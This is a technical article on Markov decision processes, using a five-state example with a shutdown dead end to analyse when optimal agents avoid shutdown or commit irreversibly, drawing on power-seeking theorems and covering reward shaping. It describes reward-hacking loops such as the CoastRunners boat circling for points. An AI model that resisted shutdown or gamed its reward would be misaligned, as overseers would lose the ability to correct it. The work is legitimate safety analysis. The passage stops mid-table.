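# How reversible moves, cycles and dead ends in an environment shape an agent's incentives

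## States, moves, cycles and dead ends

Researchers in artificial intelligence and operations research usually model repeated decision-making as a set of states, which are the situations an agent can be in, and the moves between them. These form a directed graph, where an arrow runs from one state to another if some action can take the agent there. Some moves are reversible, some form cycles, and some lead to dead ends, which are states or groups of states that no arrow leaves. What a reward-maximising agent does in the long run depends heavily on these features. They matter in AI safety because of a long-standing argument that capable agents would resist shutdown whatever their goals, and formal models of that problem often represent "off" as a dead end.

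### The model and a five-state example

The model is called a Markov decision process, or MDP. Puterman and Chan (2022), in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, build it from a planning horizon, a set of states, a set of actions for each state, transition probabilities and rewards. "Markov" means that the reward and the probabilities of the next state depend on the past only through the present state and action. A state with no exit can be modeled within this definition by giving it a single action, "do nothing", which leads back to the same state with probability 1.

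The environment below is small enough to work through by hand. The agent starts at a hub. From there it can go to a workbench, shut itself down, or enter a back room made up of two states.

| State | Possible next states | Reward per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H (hub) | H, W, S, R1 | 1 |
| W (workbench) | W, H | 3 |
| S (shutdown) | S | 2 |
| R1 (back room) | R1, R2 | 0 |
| R2 (back room) | R2, R1 | 5 |

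At each step the agent collects the reward of the state it occupies, the starting state included, and every move succeeds with certainty.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It can depend on the whole history or choose at random, but Puterman and Chan note that for infinite horizons there is always an optimal policy that does neither. A policy can therefore be as simple as one chosen move per state, and the example has 4 × 2 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 32 such policies.

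The plain sum of rewards over an endless run usually diverges, so comparing policies requires another measure. Discounted reward is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A γ near 1 makes the agent farsighted. Average reward, or gain, is the limit of (r₀ + … + r₍N−1₎)/N as the number of steps N grows. In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) trace average reward to Howard (1960) and discounted reward to Bellman (1957).

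A choice can affect discounted return without affecting average reward. If the agent shuttles between H and W forever, it collects 1, 3, 1, 3, ..., which averages 2. If it goes to S instead, it collects 1 and then 2 at every later step, which also averages 2. With γ = 0.9, however, the discounted return is (1 + 3γ)/(1 − γ²) ≈ 19.47 for shuttling and 1 + 2γ/(1 − γ) = 19 for shutting down. In general the gap is γ/(1 + γ), which stays below one half however farsighted the agent is. Because the gap is bounded, it vanishes when averaged over infinitely many steps.

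Discounting also acts like a dead end. Dewanto and Gallagher give the standard result that a discounted total equals the expected undiscounted total when the agent has a probability 1 − γ, at every step, of dropping into an absorbing state that gives no reward. Unlike S, which the agent reaches only by choosing to go there, this implicit ending comes at the same rate whatever the agent does, so the agent cannot hasten or delay it by changing its policy.

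### What "incentive" means

In this graph, an incentive is a fact about what optimal policies do. A claim about the incentive from a single reward function covers only that function. With reward 1 in S and 0 everywhere else, every optimal policy goes from H straight to S, so that reward gives an incentive to shut down. The rewards in the table above may give a different incentive.

A broader kind of claim concerns most reward functions. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define an action's optimality probability as the chance that, for a reward function drawn at random from some distribution, at least one optimal policy takes that action. This probability depends on the distribution. If the distribution always yields the function that gives reward only in S, shutdown is certain. Much of their theory is about what "most" can mean despite this dependence.

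Both claims are about optimal policies, not yet about trained systems. A network trained on rewards may be far from optimal, and it may have learned a goal other than the reward its designers specified. Turner and colleagues leave extending the results to learned policies for future work.

### Finding the components

State y is reachable from state x if some policy gets the agent from x to y with positive probability. When every move has a certain outcome, this means there is a path of arrows from x to y. Two states that are each reachable from the other belong to the same strongly connected component. Every state belongs to exactly one component, possibly as its only member.

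Classifying a graph takes three steps:

1. Find the components. For each state, list the states reachable from it and the states that can reach it. The overlap of the two lists is its component.
2. Shrink each component to a single node and order the nodes by the arrows that remain. No loop can survive the shrinking, because a loop through two components would have made them one.
3. Mark the components that no arrow leaves. A finite graph always has at least one.

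For the example the lists come out as follows.

| State | Reachable from it | Able to reach it | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H | H, W, S, R1, R2 | H, W | {H, W} |
| W | H, W, S, R1, R2 | H, W | {H, W} |
| S | S | H, W, S | {S} |
| R1 | R1, R2 | H, W, R1, R2 | {R1, R2} |
| R2 | R1, R2 | H, W, R1, R2 | {R1, R2} |

So there are three components. Arrows run from {H, W} to {S} and from {H, W} to {R1, R2}, and nothing leaves either of the last two. (On a large graph two depth-first searches do the same job, one along the arrows and one against them, in time proportional to the number of states and arrows.)

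A cycle is a path that returns to its starting point. An agent with a fixed deterministic policy and no chance in its moves always ends up in one. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) explain in *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* that, with finitely many states, some state must recur, and from then on the agent repeats the same moves. The example has seven cycles that repeat no state before returning to the start: five in which the agent stays put, one between H and W, and one between R1 and R2.

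Turner and colleagues call a state a one-cycle if the agent can choose to stay in it. In an absorbing or terminal state, every action keeps the agent there. All five states of the example are one-cycles, but only S is absorbing. Both kinds of state appear in a drawing as a node with a small loop, even though an agent that has stayed at W can still leave at the next step and an agent at S cannot.

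A place with no exit is not necessarily bad either. A trap is a state or region that the agent cannot leave and where the best reward it can get is lower than the best it could get before entering. Measured by average reward, S is a trap because an agent at H can still go to R2 and get 5 per step, while an agent at S gets 2 per step forever. The agent also cannot leave the back room, but the back room is not a trap because its average of 5 is the highest available anywhere.

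### Recurrent states and the classes of MDP

Components are a matter of the graph alone. Whether a state is recurrent depends also on the policy. Under a given policy, a state is recurrent if an agent that leaves it is certain to come back, and therefore visits it infinitely often. It is transient if the expected number of visits is finite. H is recurrent under a policy that stays there and transient under a policy that goes to S. A recurrent class is a set of states that all reach one another under the policy and that the agent, following that policy, never leaves. (The share of time a policy spends in each state in the long run, its recurrent state distribution, is the form in which theorems about incentives use this idea.)

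Under one policy, the agent moves from W to H, from H to S and from R1 to R2, and stays when it is at R2. This policy has two recurrent classes, {S} and {R2}, and the other three states are transient. All 32 policies have at least two recurrent classes, because S always forms one and the back room always contains another.

The standard types of MDP are defined by which recurrent classes their policies can produce. The right-hand columns of the table show whether each definition holds for the whole example and for H and W alone, with the arrows to S and R1 deleted.

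| Class | Requirement | {H, W} alone | Whole example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrent | Under every policy, all states form one recurrent class | No | No |
| Unichain | Under every policy there is one recurrent class, perhaps with transient states besides | No | No |
| Communicating | Every state is reachable from every other under some policy | Yes | No |
| Weakly communicating | One closed set of mutually reachable states; all other states are transient under every policy | Yes | No |
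| Multichain (strict sense) | Some policy has two or more recurrent classes | Yes | Yes |

Arora and colleagues stress that the main distinction is between properties that must hold under every policy and properties that need only hold under some policy. An MDP is unichain if every policy produces a single recurrent class. When moves are deterministic, this holds exactly when any two cycles share a state, so two states where the agent can stay put are enough to break it. H and W fail because an agent that stays wherever it starts has two possible long-run outcomes, although it could move from either state to the other at any time.

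*On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2024) traces the communicating class to Bather in 1973 and the weakly communicating class to Platzman in 1977. When moves are deterministic, an environment is weakly communicating exactly when all the cycles in its graph lie in a single component. The five-state example has cycles in all three of its components, so it is not weakly communicating.

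Dewanto and Gallagher point out that "multichain" has a strict sense, given in the table, and a loose sense that covers any MDP. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) uses the loose sense, so its multichain class contains all the others.

Another test for the communicating property needs no lists. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives an equivalent definition, under which an MDP is communicating if every policy that gives all actions some probability is recurrent. The test is therefore whether an agent moving at random ever stops visiting some state for good. Suppose the agent in the example chooses evenly among the available moves, and let E(H) and E(W) be the expected number of steps it spends in {H, W}, starting from each. Then E(H) = 1 + ¼E(H) + ¼E(W) and E(W) = 1 + ½E(W) + ½E(H), which gives E(H) = 3. Starting from the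 hub, the agent takes three steps on average to leave the hub and workbench for good, and it is equally likely to end up in S or in the back room.

An agent is guaranteed to be able to recover from a mistake only if its MDP is at least weakly communicating, according to *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (Yu and Heidt, 2026). In a weakly communicating MDP, the best attainable average reward is the same from every starting state, because a policy can steer the agent out of any bad patch. In other MDPs, the best average can vary by starting state, as it does between S (2) and R1 (5), and a policy can commit the agent permanently to the lower average. Yu and Heidt give the example of a robot that descends a slope too steep for it to climb again. They place essentially any real system with irrevocable decisions outside the weakly communicating class.

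Chance complicates the three-step procedure. Suppose the move from H to W had a 1 per cent chance of landing the agent in S. Arrows would still run both ways between H and W, so the overlap test would keep them in one component. But no policy could alternate between them for ever, because the agent would be shut down after an average of 100 attempts to move from H to W. Yu and Heidt handle this with a level-by-level decomposition, also due to Bather. It first sets aside the groups of mutually reachable states that no action can leave, along with any state from which every policy is certain to end up in such a group. It then deletes every action that has any chance of leading out of the remaining states, and repeats both steps on what is left.

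Without the slip, this method finds {S} and {R1, R2} at the first level and {H, W} at the next, the same three groups as before. With the slip, it deletes the move from H to W and puts H and W on separate levels. This is correct for determining where an agent can stay indefinitely. The decomposition uses only which transitions are possible, so a one-in-a-billion slip gives the same result as a one-in-a-hundred slip. The method therefore doesn't require estimating probabilities, but it also doesn't show how long the agent is likely to last.

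### Three ideas that share the words "reversible" and "ergodic"

For incentives, the most important sense of "reversible" is that the agent can undo a move. Daum, Torralba and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning*, define this for automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal. An action is undoable in a state if some sequence of actions leads from its outcome back to exactly that state. In ZenoTravel, a standard test problem about aircraft, no single action reverses a flight, but refuelling, flying back and refuelling again restores the original state. Daum and colleagues also prove that an agent can always get back to its initial state if and only if every action is undoable.

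On the graph, the agent can undo a move from x to y exactly when x and y share a component. In the example, this is true of nine of the eleven arrows, all except H to S and H to R1. Undoing a move restores the state but not the time or reward lost on the round trip. When moves are random and the standard is a positive probability of return, a way back that works one time in a thousand still counts. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, require probability 1 instead. In a finite MDP where every state is reachable from every other, the two standards are equivalent because the agent can keep trying.

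Physicists mean something else by "reversible". Dynamics are time-reversible in their sense when each state has only one possible predecessor, so that the present fixes the past as well as the future. Take the policy that goes from W to H and stays at H. An observer who finds the agent at H cannot tell whether it was at H or at W one step earlier, so the dynamics are not time-reversible, although the agent could walk back to W whenever it liked. A counter that goes up by one at each step is the opposite case: every value has a single predecessor, and there is no returning to any of them. (The counter needs infinitely many states. In a finite graph, dynamics with a single predecessor for each state consist entirely of cycles, and everything does come round again.)

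In the statistician's sense, a reward process is ergodic if the average reward of a single agent over a very long time equals the average across a very large number of agents at one moment. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, give a non-ergodic example in which a delivery robot earns 100 points for a delivery and loses one point for each time step. A direct route takes 10 steps and carries a 1 per cent risk that someone in the crowd destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route has the higher expected reward per trip, at about 89 points against 80. But a robot that always takes it has a 37 per cent chance of surviving its first hundred trips, and in the long run it is almost sure to be destroyed and earn nothing further.

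The five-state example can fail in the same way. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin at H to choose between S and R1, and goes from R1 to R2 and stays there. Averaged over many agents, the reward late in the run is (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5 per step, but half of the agents get 2 and the other half get 5.

Reversible moves are neither necessary nor sufficient for ergodic rewards. An agent that always goes from H to S makes a move it can never undo, yet its average reward settles to 2 in every run, and so does the average across agents. Now suppose H and W are cut off from the other states, so that the agent can undo every move. If half the agents start in each state and stay there, each agent's average is 1 or 3, while the average across agents is 2. Baumann and colleagues also describe a betting game with no dead end, in which each round adds 50 per cent to the stake or takes away 40 per cent. If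 an agent stakes everything each round, its expected wealth grows by 5 per cent a round, while its most likely wealth shrinks by about the same rate.

The confusion gets worse because "ergodic" is also a label for MDPs, and authors attach it to different classes.

| Use of "ergodic" | Requirement | Do H and W alone qualify? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moldovan and Abbeel, of an MDP | Every state reachable from every other under a suitable policy | Yes |
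| Baumann and colleagues, of an MDP | A single recurrent class under every deterministic policy | No |
| Dewanto and Gallagher, of a set of states under one policy | Recurrent, with no fixed rhythm to the returns | Not if the agent shuttles, since it is back at H only every second step |
| Baumann and colleagues, of a reward process | Average over time equals average over agents | Depends on the policy |

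The first row is the communicating property under another name, and much of the literature on safe exploration uses this sense. Moldovan and Abbeel informally describe such an environment as one where any mistake can be forgiven eventually. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, count an MDP as reversible only if it is ergodic in this sense. Their counterexample is a robot arm that pushes an object out of its own reach and then has no way to retrieve it. Most guarantees for learning algorithms assume that this kind of thing cannot happen. Moldovan and Abbeel object that authors present this assumption as a harmless technical condition when it rarely holds in practice. For example, a robot helicopter that has crashed cannot recover on its own.

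## Finding the cycle in which an optimal policy settles

In a graph without chance, an agent with a fixed deterministic policy eventually reaches a cycle and repeats it. Turner, Smith and colleagues show in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (2019), an early version of their paper on power-seeking, that the path to this cycle has at most |S| − 1 moves, where |S| is the number of states. Rewards on the path don't affect the long-run average, so a policy's average reward is the mean reward of its cycle. An agent that maximises average reward therefore heads for the reachable cycle with the highest mean. For an agent that discounts future rewards, the path's length and the rewards along it also matter, and whether reaching that cycle is worthwhile depends on the discount factor γ.

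### Why no policy beats the best cycle

An agent at H in the five-state example can reach all seven cycles. Staying at R2 has the highest mean of these, so the agent's best average is at least 5.

No policy can average more than 5 per step in the long run, even if it depends on the whole history and never settles into a repeating pattern. To see why, let λ be the highest cycle mean, which is 5 here. Any walk of N steps can be split up by removing a loop each time the walk returns to a state it has already visited. This leaves a path with no repeated states, which has fewer than |S| moves. Every loop has a mean of at most λ, so the total reward is at most λN plus a constant that does not grow with N. The average reward per step therefore cannot exceed λ as N goes to infinity.

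*Regret Analysis in Deterministic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same cutting to show that a best cycle never needs to visit a state twice per lap. For example, the lap H, W, W has a mean of 7/3. It splits into the cycle H–W, with mean 2, and a stay at W, with mean 3, so the agent does better by just staying at W.

One can also check a claimed best mean λ quickly, without listing cycles, by finding a number V(x) for each state x such that r(x) − λ + V(y) ≤ V(x) for every arrow from x to y, where r(x) is the reward at x. Adding these inequalities around any cycle cancels the V terms and shows that the cycle's mean is at most λ. Zhong and Ye (2026) use sums of this kind to prove policies optimal in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*. For the example, λ = 5 works with V = 0 at R2, −5 at R1, −9 at H, −11 at W and −5 at S. Except at S, these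 numbers are what the agent loses on the way to R2, compared with already being there.

### Karp's algorithm

Listing every cycle is practical for five states but not for many more. A graph of 20 states with arrows between all of them has more than 10¹⁷ cycles. Karp (1978) found a way to compute the lowest cycle mean without listing the cycles. *Discovering Interesting Cycles in Directed Graphs* (2019) points out that reversing the sign of every reward turns this into a method for finding the highest mean.

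1. Keep only the states that the agent can reach, and split them into strongly connected components. Every cycle lies inside one component. Give each arrow the reward of the state it leaves.
2. In a component with n states, pick any state as the source. Set D₀ to 0 at the source and leave it undefined elsewhere.
3. For k = 1, 2, …, n, compute Dₖ(v), the largest total reward of a walk of exactly k moves from the source to v. This is the largest value of Dₖ₋₁(u) + r(u) over all arrows from some u to v. Record which u gave it.
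4. For each v, compute (Dₙ(v) − Dₖ(v))/(n − k) for every k below n, skipping undefined entries, and keep the smallest result.
5. The largest of these numbers over all v is the best mean in the component. Take the highest across components.

To find the cycle itself, *Rigorous computation of expansion in one-dimensional dynamics* (2025) traces the records from step 3 back from the winning state. The resulting walk makes n moves among n states, so it must repeat a state, and the loop between the two visits is a best cycle.

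For the component {H, W}, with H as the source, the totals are as follows.

| State | D₀ | D₁ | D₂ | Ratios | Smallest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H | 0 | 1 | 4 | (4 − 0)/2 = 2 and (4 − 1)/1 = 3 | 2 |
| W | undefined | 1 | 4 | (4 − 1)/1 = 3 | 3 |

The larger of the two results is 3. Tracing back from W gives the walk H, W, W, which loops by staying at W. The algorithm needs no change to handle arrows from a state to itself, as *Periodicity of identifying codes in strips* (2016) notes. The same procedure gives 2 for {S} and 5 for {R1, R2}.

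The formula can be proved by subtracting λ from every reward, which lowers every ratio by λ. No cycle then has a positive total reward, so cutting loops out of a walk never reduces its reward, and some walk of fewer than n moves is at least as good as the best walk of n moves to the same state. The smallest ratio at each state is therefore zero or less. It is exactly zero at the state the agent reaches by taking the best path to a best cycle and going round it until it has made n moves. The largest of these smallest ratios is therefore zero, and adding λ back to every reward raises it to λ.

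On a graph with m arrows, the algorithm takes time proportional to n × m. According to *Approximating the minimum cycle mean* (2013), the algorithm's main drawback is that it takes as long on easy graphs as on hard ones. When rewards are whole numbers, a randomised method in *Negative-Weight Single-Source Shortest Paths in Near-Linear Time* (2023) takes time close to proportional to m.

Howard's policy iteration, a more familiar method, can do much worse. It evaluates the current policy, improves the choice at every state at once, and repeats. Zhong and Ye built deterministic graphs on which it works through cycles in the order of binary counting. On a graph with 880 states and 2,860 actions in total, it runs for more than six million rounds without closing half the gap between its first policy and the best one. Karp's algorithm would need about 2.5 million arrow checks in total on the same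 graph. Anyone who infers an agent's incentives from a solver's output should therefore check that the solver has finished, because an intermediate policy can stay in a poor cycle for a very long time.

### When moves are random

When moves are random, the agent settles into a recurrent class instead of a cycle. The average reward in a class is the average of its state rewards, weighted by the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state. Suppose an attempt to stay at W fails one time in a hundred and drops the agent at H, and the agent then goes straight back to W. On average, the agent spends 100 of every 101 steps at W, for an average reward of 301/101 ≈ 2.98. If a policy can lead to several classes, its expected average reward is the average of the classes' rewards, weighted by the chance of ending up in each. Karp's algorithm no longer applies, but linear programming still finds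 the best policy efficiently, according to *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023).

They also warn that average reward can jump when a policy changes only slightly. In the example, an agent that stays at W, but would go from H to S if it were ever at H, has an average reward of 3. If it instead moves from W to H with probability 0.001 per step, it eventually shuts itself down, and its average is 2. At γ = 0.9, the same change lowers its discounted return only from 30 to about 29.9.

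### When the agent commits

A discounting agent at H has three serious options. Settling at W is worth 1 + 3γ/(1 − γ), crossing the back room to R2 is worth 1 + 5γ²/(1 − γ), and shutting down is worth 1 + 2γ/(1 − γ).

| γ | Settle at W | Cross to R2 | Shut down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 9.17 | 5.67 |
| 0.9 | 28 | 41.5 | 19 |

Shutting down is never optimal, because W gives more reward at every step after the first. The other two options tie when 3γ = 5γ², at γ = 0.6. The agent settles where it could still change course if γ is lower, and makes a move it can never undo if γ is higher. The graph and the rewards are the same in both cases, so whether an optimal agent commits irreversibly also depends on γ.

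The threshold also depends on where the agent starts. From W, staying is worth 3/(1 − γ), while going back through H to the back room is worth 3 + γ + 5γ³/(1 − γ). The two values are equal when 5γ² − γ − 2 = 0, which gives γ ≈ 0.74. With γ = 0.7, an agent that starts at H enters the back room and remains there, while one that starts at W never leaves W.

The agent needs a higher γ to make a longer crossing. If there are d states paying 0 on the way to R2 instead of one, the agent crosses from H only when γ is above the d-th root of 0.6, which is 0.95 for ten states and 0.995 for a hundred. The threshold also rises when the gain from crossing is small. With a single state paying 0, and R2 paying 3.03 instead of 5, the agent would cross only with γ above 0.99. Turner and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that, however close γ is to 1, there is some reward function whose optimal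 policy will still change as γ gets closer.

### Policies that stay optimal as γ approaches 1

For any single reward function, the optimal policy eventually stops changing as γ approaches 1. A policy is Blackwell-optimal, after David Blackwell's 1962 work, if it is optimal for every γ above some value less than 1. In the example, the Blackwell-optimal policy goes from W to H to R1 to R2, then stays there.

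Every finite MDP has such a policy. The proof that Grand-Clément and Petrik present starts from the fact that the return of a fixed policy solves a system of linear equations, which makes it a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' returns is also such a ratio, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many values of γ. Since there are finitely many policies, there is a last value of γ at which any two change places, and the ranking is fixed after it. The range of γ therefore splits into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy, as *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) observes. The example has three segments, which meet at γ = 0.6 and about 0.74.

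Turner and colleagues show that, in a deterministic graph, some reward function makes the optimal policy at a state depend on γ if and only if the agent can face a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. The example meets this condition because W and R1 are both one move from H, and R1 leads to R2, which the agent can't reach in one move from H or W. They also show that the ranking of any two courses of action reverses at most 2|S| − 2 times as γ varies.

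The optimal policy can switch more than once as γ increases, so a more farsighted agent may return to a choice that a less farsighted one rejected. In an example from Grand-Clément and Petrik, one action is always worth 1 and another is worth 6γ − 8γ². The second is better only when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2. They prove that, for any set of an even number of values of γ, some environment has an optimal policy that switches between two actions at exactly those values. Testing an agent at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 therefore doesn't establish what an optimal agent does at 0.999, or even at 0.95.

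*Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) gives a value of γ above which every optimal policy in a deterministic graph also maximises average reward. For a graph with n ≥ 5 states and whole-number rewards between −B and B, this holds when (1 − γ)/γ is below 1/(4B·C), where C = (n + 1)n(n − 1)/6. In the example, the bound is 1/400, so any γ above about 0.9975 is high enough. The true threshold of 0.74 is much lower, but finding it required comparing policies, while the bound can be calculated from just the number of states and the size of the rewards.

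Random moves can push the required γ extremely close to 1. In a construction by Allamigeon and colleagues, the agent can stay at the bottom of a ladder for a reward of 0, or accept a negative reward to try to climb it. The top gives a reward of 1 per step forever. In a version with ten states, each attempt from the bottom gives a reward of −1, each of the nine moves up succeeds one time in ten, and any failure returns the agent to the bottom. An agent that maximises average reward tries to climb, but a discounting agent does so only if γ is within about a billionth of 1.

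### Slow escapes

The same effect can make a reversible graph behave like an irreversible one. Suppose a state pays 0 and the agent gets out of it with probability ε at each step, into a region that pays 1 per step for ever. The region is worth G = 1/(1 − γ). The value V of the slow state satisfies V = γ(εG + (1 − ε)V), which gives

V/G = γε / (1 − γ(1 − ε)).

If discounting stands for a chance 1 − γ of the run ending at each step, this ratio is the probability that the agent escapes before the run ends. It therefore depends on how ε compares with 1 − γ. With ε = 0.001, the average wait to escape is 1,000 steps.

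| γ | Value of slow state, as share of region | Loss from falling in | Loss if there were no exit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 9% | 91 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 50% | 500 | 1,000 |
| 0.9999 | 91% | 909 | 10,000 |

At γ = 0.99, an optimal agent will give up almost as much to avoid the slow state as it would to avoid a true trap. At γ = 0.9999, the exit from the slow state removes about nine-tenths of the loss.

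If the agent can also step from the region into the slow state, the MDP is communicating. By average reward, both states are worth exactly 1, so entering the slow state doesn't lower the agent's long-run average. Baumann and colleagues call a state escapable if the agent can leave it and reach the best recurrent class. That is the right condition for long-run averages, but it doesn't limit how long the agent takes to get there. A communicating graph can therefore contain states that an agent with an ordinary discount factor treats as traps, and adding a rare exit to a dead end may barely change the agent's incentives.

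The value of waiting also depends on how much the waiting time varies around its average. A corridor that always takes 1,000 steps is worth γ¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much as the region at its far end. At γ = 0.9999 this is 90 per cent, about the same as for the random exit. At γ = 0.99 it is 0.004 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for the random exit, because an agent in the corridor has no chance of getting out early.

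### Two errors in using average reward

One error is to trust average reward when the agent will not run for long. If the agent in the example starts at H and runs for three steps, settling at W yields 7 in total and crossing to R2 yields 6. With four steps the totals are 10 and 11. If the crossing had a hundred states paying 0, the agent would need more than 251 steps to come out ahead, although the best average would still be 5. Before using the best cycle to predict behaviour, it is worth working out this break-even time and comparing it with the length of the run. (The best cycle may also be one that nobody intended, if the reward is badly designed.)

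The other error is to ignore the rewards collected on the way. Two policies can have the same average reward even though a discounting agent clearly prefers one. If the back room is closed and the agent cannot stay at W, shuttling between H and W ties with shutting down for the best average reward. Only shuttling is Blackwell-optimal, because its discounted return is always higher. An analyst who looked only at averages would miss this incentive to avoid shutdown. Such ties are rare. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), proves that the two criteria agree for almost all reward functions.

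Even without a tie, rewards on the way to a cycle can determine which cycle an optimal policy settles in at any given γ. If R1 gave a reward of −100 instead of 0, the best average reward from H would still be 5 and the Blackwell-optimal policy would still cross. But the threshold γ for crossing from H would rise from 0.6 to 103/105, about 0.98.

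## Checking the reward for loops that pay and endings worth seeking

An agent that maximises average reward settles into the reachable cycle with the highest mean reward, so a small change to the reward can move it to a different cycle. Designers routinely change the reward by adding bonuses for progress, because the reward for finishing a task often comes too late to guide learning. If a bonus is badly placed, the agent can earn more reward by going in circles than by finishing. Designers also choose the zero point of the reward scale, often without much thought, and a poor choice can make the agent seek or avoid the states where a run ends.

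### Bonuses that make a cycle pay

Suppose the designer of the five-state example wants the agent at the workbench, W, and adds a bonus x for every move from H to W. Cycling between H and W then yields 1 + x + 3 every two steps, a mean of 2 + x/2 per step. When x is above 2, cycling beats staying at W, where the agent gets the bonus only once. When x is above 6, cycling also beats staying at R2, and the agent will keep leaving the workbench to collect the bonus for returning.

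A discounting agent switches to the loop at a smaller bonus, because the first bonus comes immediately, while the agent has to pass through R1 before it gets any reward from R2. At γ = 0.9, shuttling from H is worth (3.7 + x)/0.19 and crossing to R2 is worth 41.5, so the loop is worth more once x exceeds about 4.2.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of positions leading to a goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for each move towards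 it. One move forward and one back then yield 2 − 1 = 1, so an undiscounted agent that goes back and forth for long enough collects more reward than it could by reaching the goal.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a loop that arose from a game's own score rather than from an added bonus. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI assumed that this score would reflect how well an agent raced. Its agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, timing each lap to hit them as they returned. The boat repeatedly caught fire and crashed into others, yet the agent scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

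### Potential-based shaping

There is a way to reward progress without creating such loops. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged whatever the potentials are. (The online notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975.)

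Suppose γ = 0.9, W has a potential of 10, and every other state has a potential of 0. The move from H to W now earns a bonus of 9. The move back brings a penalty of 10 one step later, which is discounted to 9, so the lap gains nothing. If the agent stays at W instead, it receives a penalty of 1 at every later step, and these penalties also have a discounted total of 9.

The same cancellation happens on every route. The agent gains each state's potential on arrival and loses it, with the same discount weight, on its next move. After T moves the bonuses therefore add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last. If the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, which leaves every policy with a total bonus of −Φ(s₀), which the agent cannot influence.

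*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) points out that single moves within a loop can still earn a positive bonus, and only the loop's total is fixed. This can matter during training, before the agent has learned what follows those moves. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that if potentials are negative, a small step in the wrong direction can earn a positive bonus. With γ = 0.99, for example, moving from a potential of −50 to −50.4 earns about 0.1.

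To check whether an existing bonus is potential-based, one can try to solve for Φ. The bonus x for moving from H to W is not potential-based. If it were, the bonus for staying at a state s would be (γ − 1)Φ(s). The agent gets no bonus for staying at H or W, so Φ would have to be 0 at both. The bonus for moving from H to W would then also be 0, not x.

A bonus that fails this test can still be harmless on a particular graph. Ng and colleagues proved that only potential-based additions are guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy when one knows nothing more about the environment, but an auditor who has the graph does know more. For example, a bonus of 4 on the move from H to W is not potential-based, but at γ = 0.9 the agent still crosses to R2.

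The guarantee also depends on using the agent's own discount factor. Suppose W has a potential of −30 and the other states 0, again with γ = 0.9 in the formula. Entering W then brings a penalty of 27, and each step spent there adds 3 to the reward. These cancel exactly for an agent that discounts at 0.9. But an agent that maximises average reward earns 6 per step in W and prefers it to R2, because a one-time penalty doesn't change the long-run average. A search for the best cycle should therefore use F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which adds up to exactly zero around every cycle.

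Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) gives another explanation of why shaping is safe. For a learner that keeps a table of action values, adding F has the same effect on learning as starting each value at Φ(s) instead of 0. The potential is a first guess that experience corrects. Bahrpeyma notes that this equivalence need not hold for neural networks or for every rule for choosing actions.

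Later work relaxed the requirement that the potential stay fixed. Bahrpeyma sets out a 2012 theorem by Devlin and Kudenko that allows the potential to change during training if each bonus uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this theorem to keep improving a potential throughout training. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 method for converting any bonus into a potential-based one. Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that this method can still change the optimal policy, and they proposed shrinking the bonus to zero by the end of training instead. None of these guarantees covers a learned reward that replaces the original one, as in training from human feedback, because the original reward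 is no longer in the signal.

### Endings and the zero point

Adding a constant c to every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies if the process never ends. The reward at every step rises by c under every policy, so every discounted return rises by c/(1 − γ) and every average reward rises by c.

If a run ends after T steps and all later rewards are 0, adding c to the reward at each step raises the return by only c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ). This increase depends on T, which the agent may be able to control. A positive c favours long runs and a negative c favours short ones.

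In the example, suppose S gives a reward of 0 and every other state gives −1, with γ = 0.9. An agent at H can keep operating forever or go straight to S.

| Rewards | Value of staying in operation | Value of shutting down |
| --- | --- | --- |
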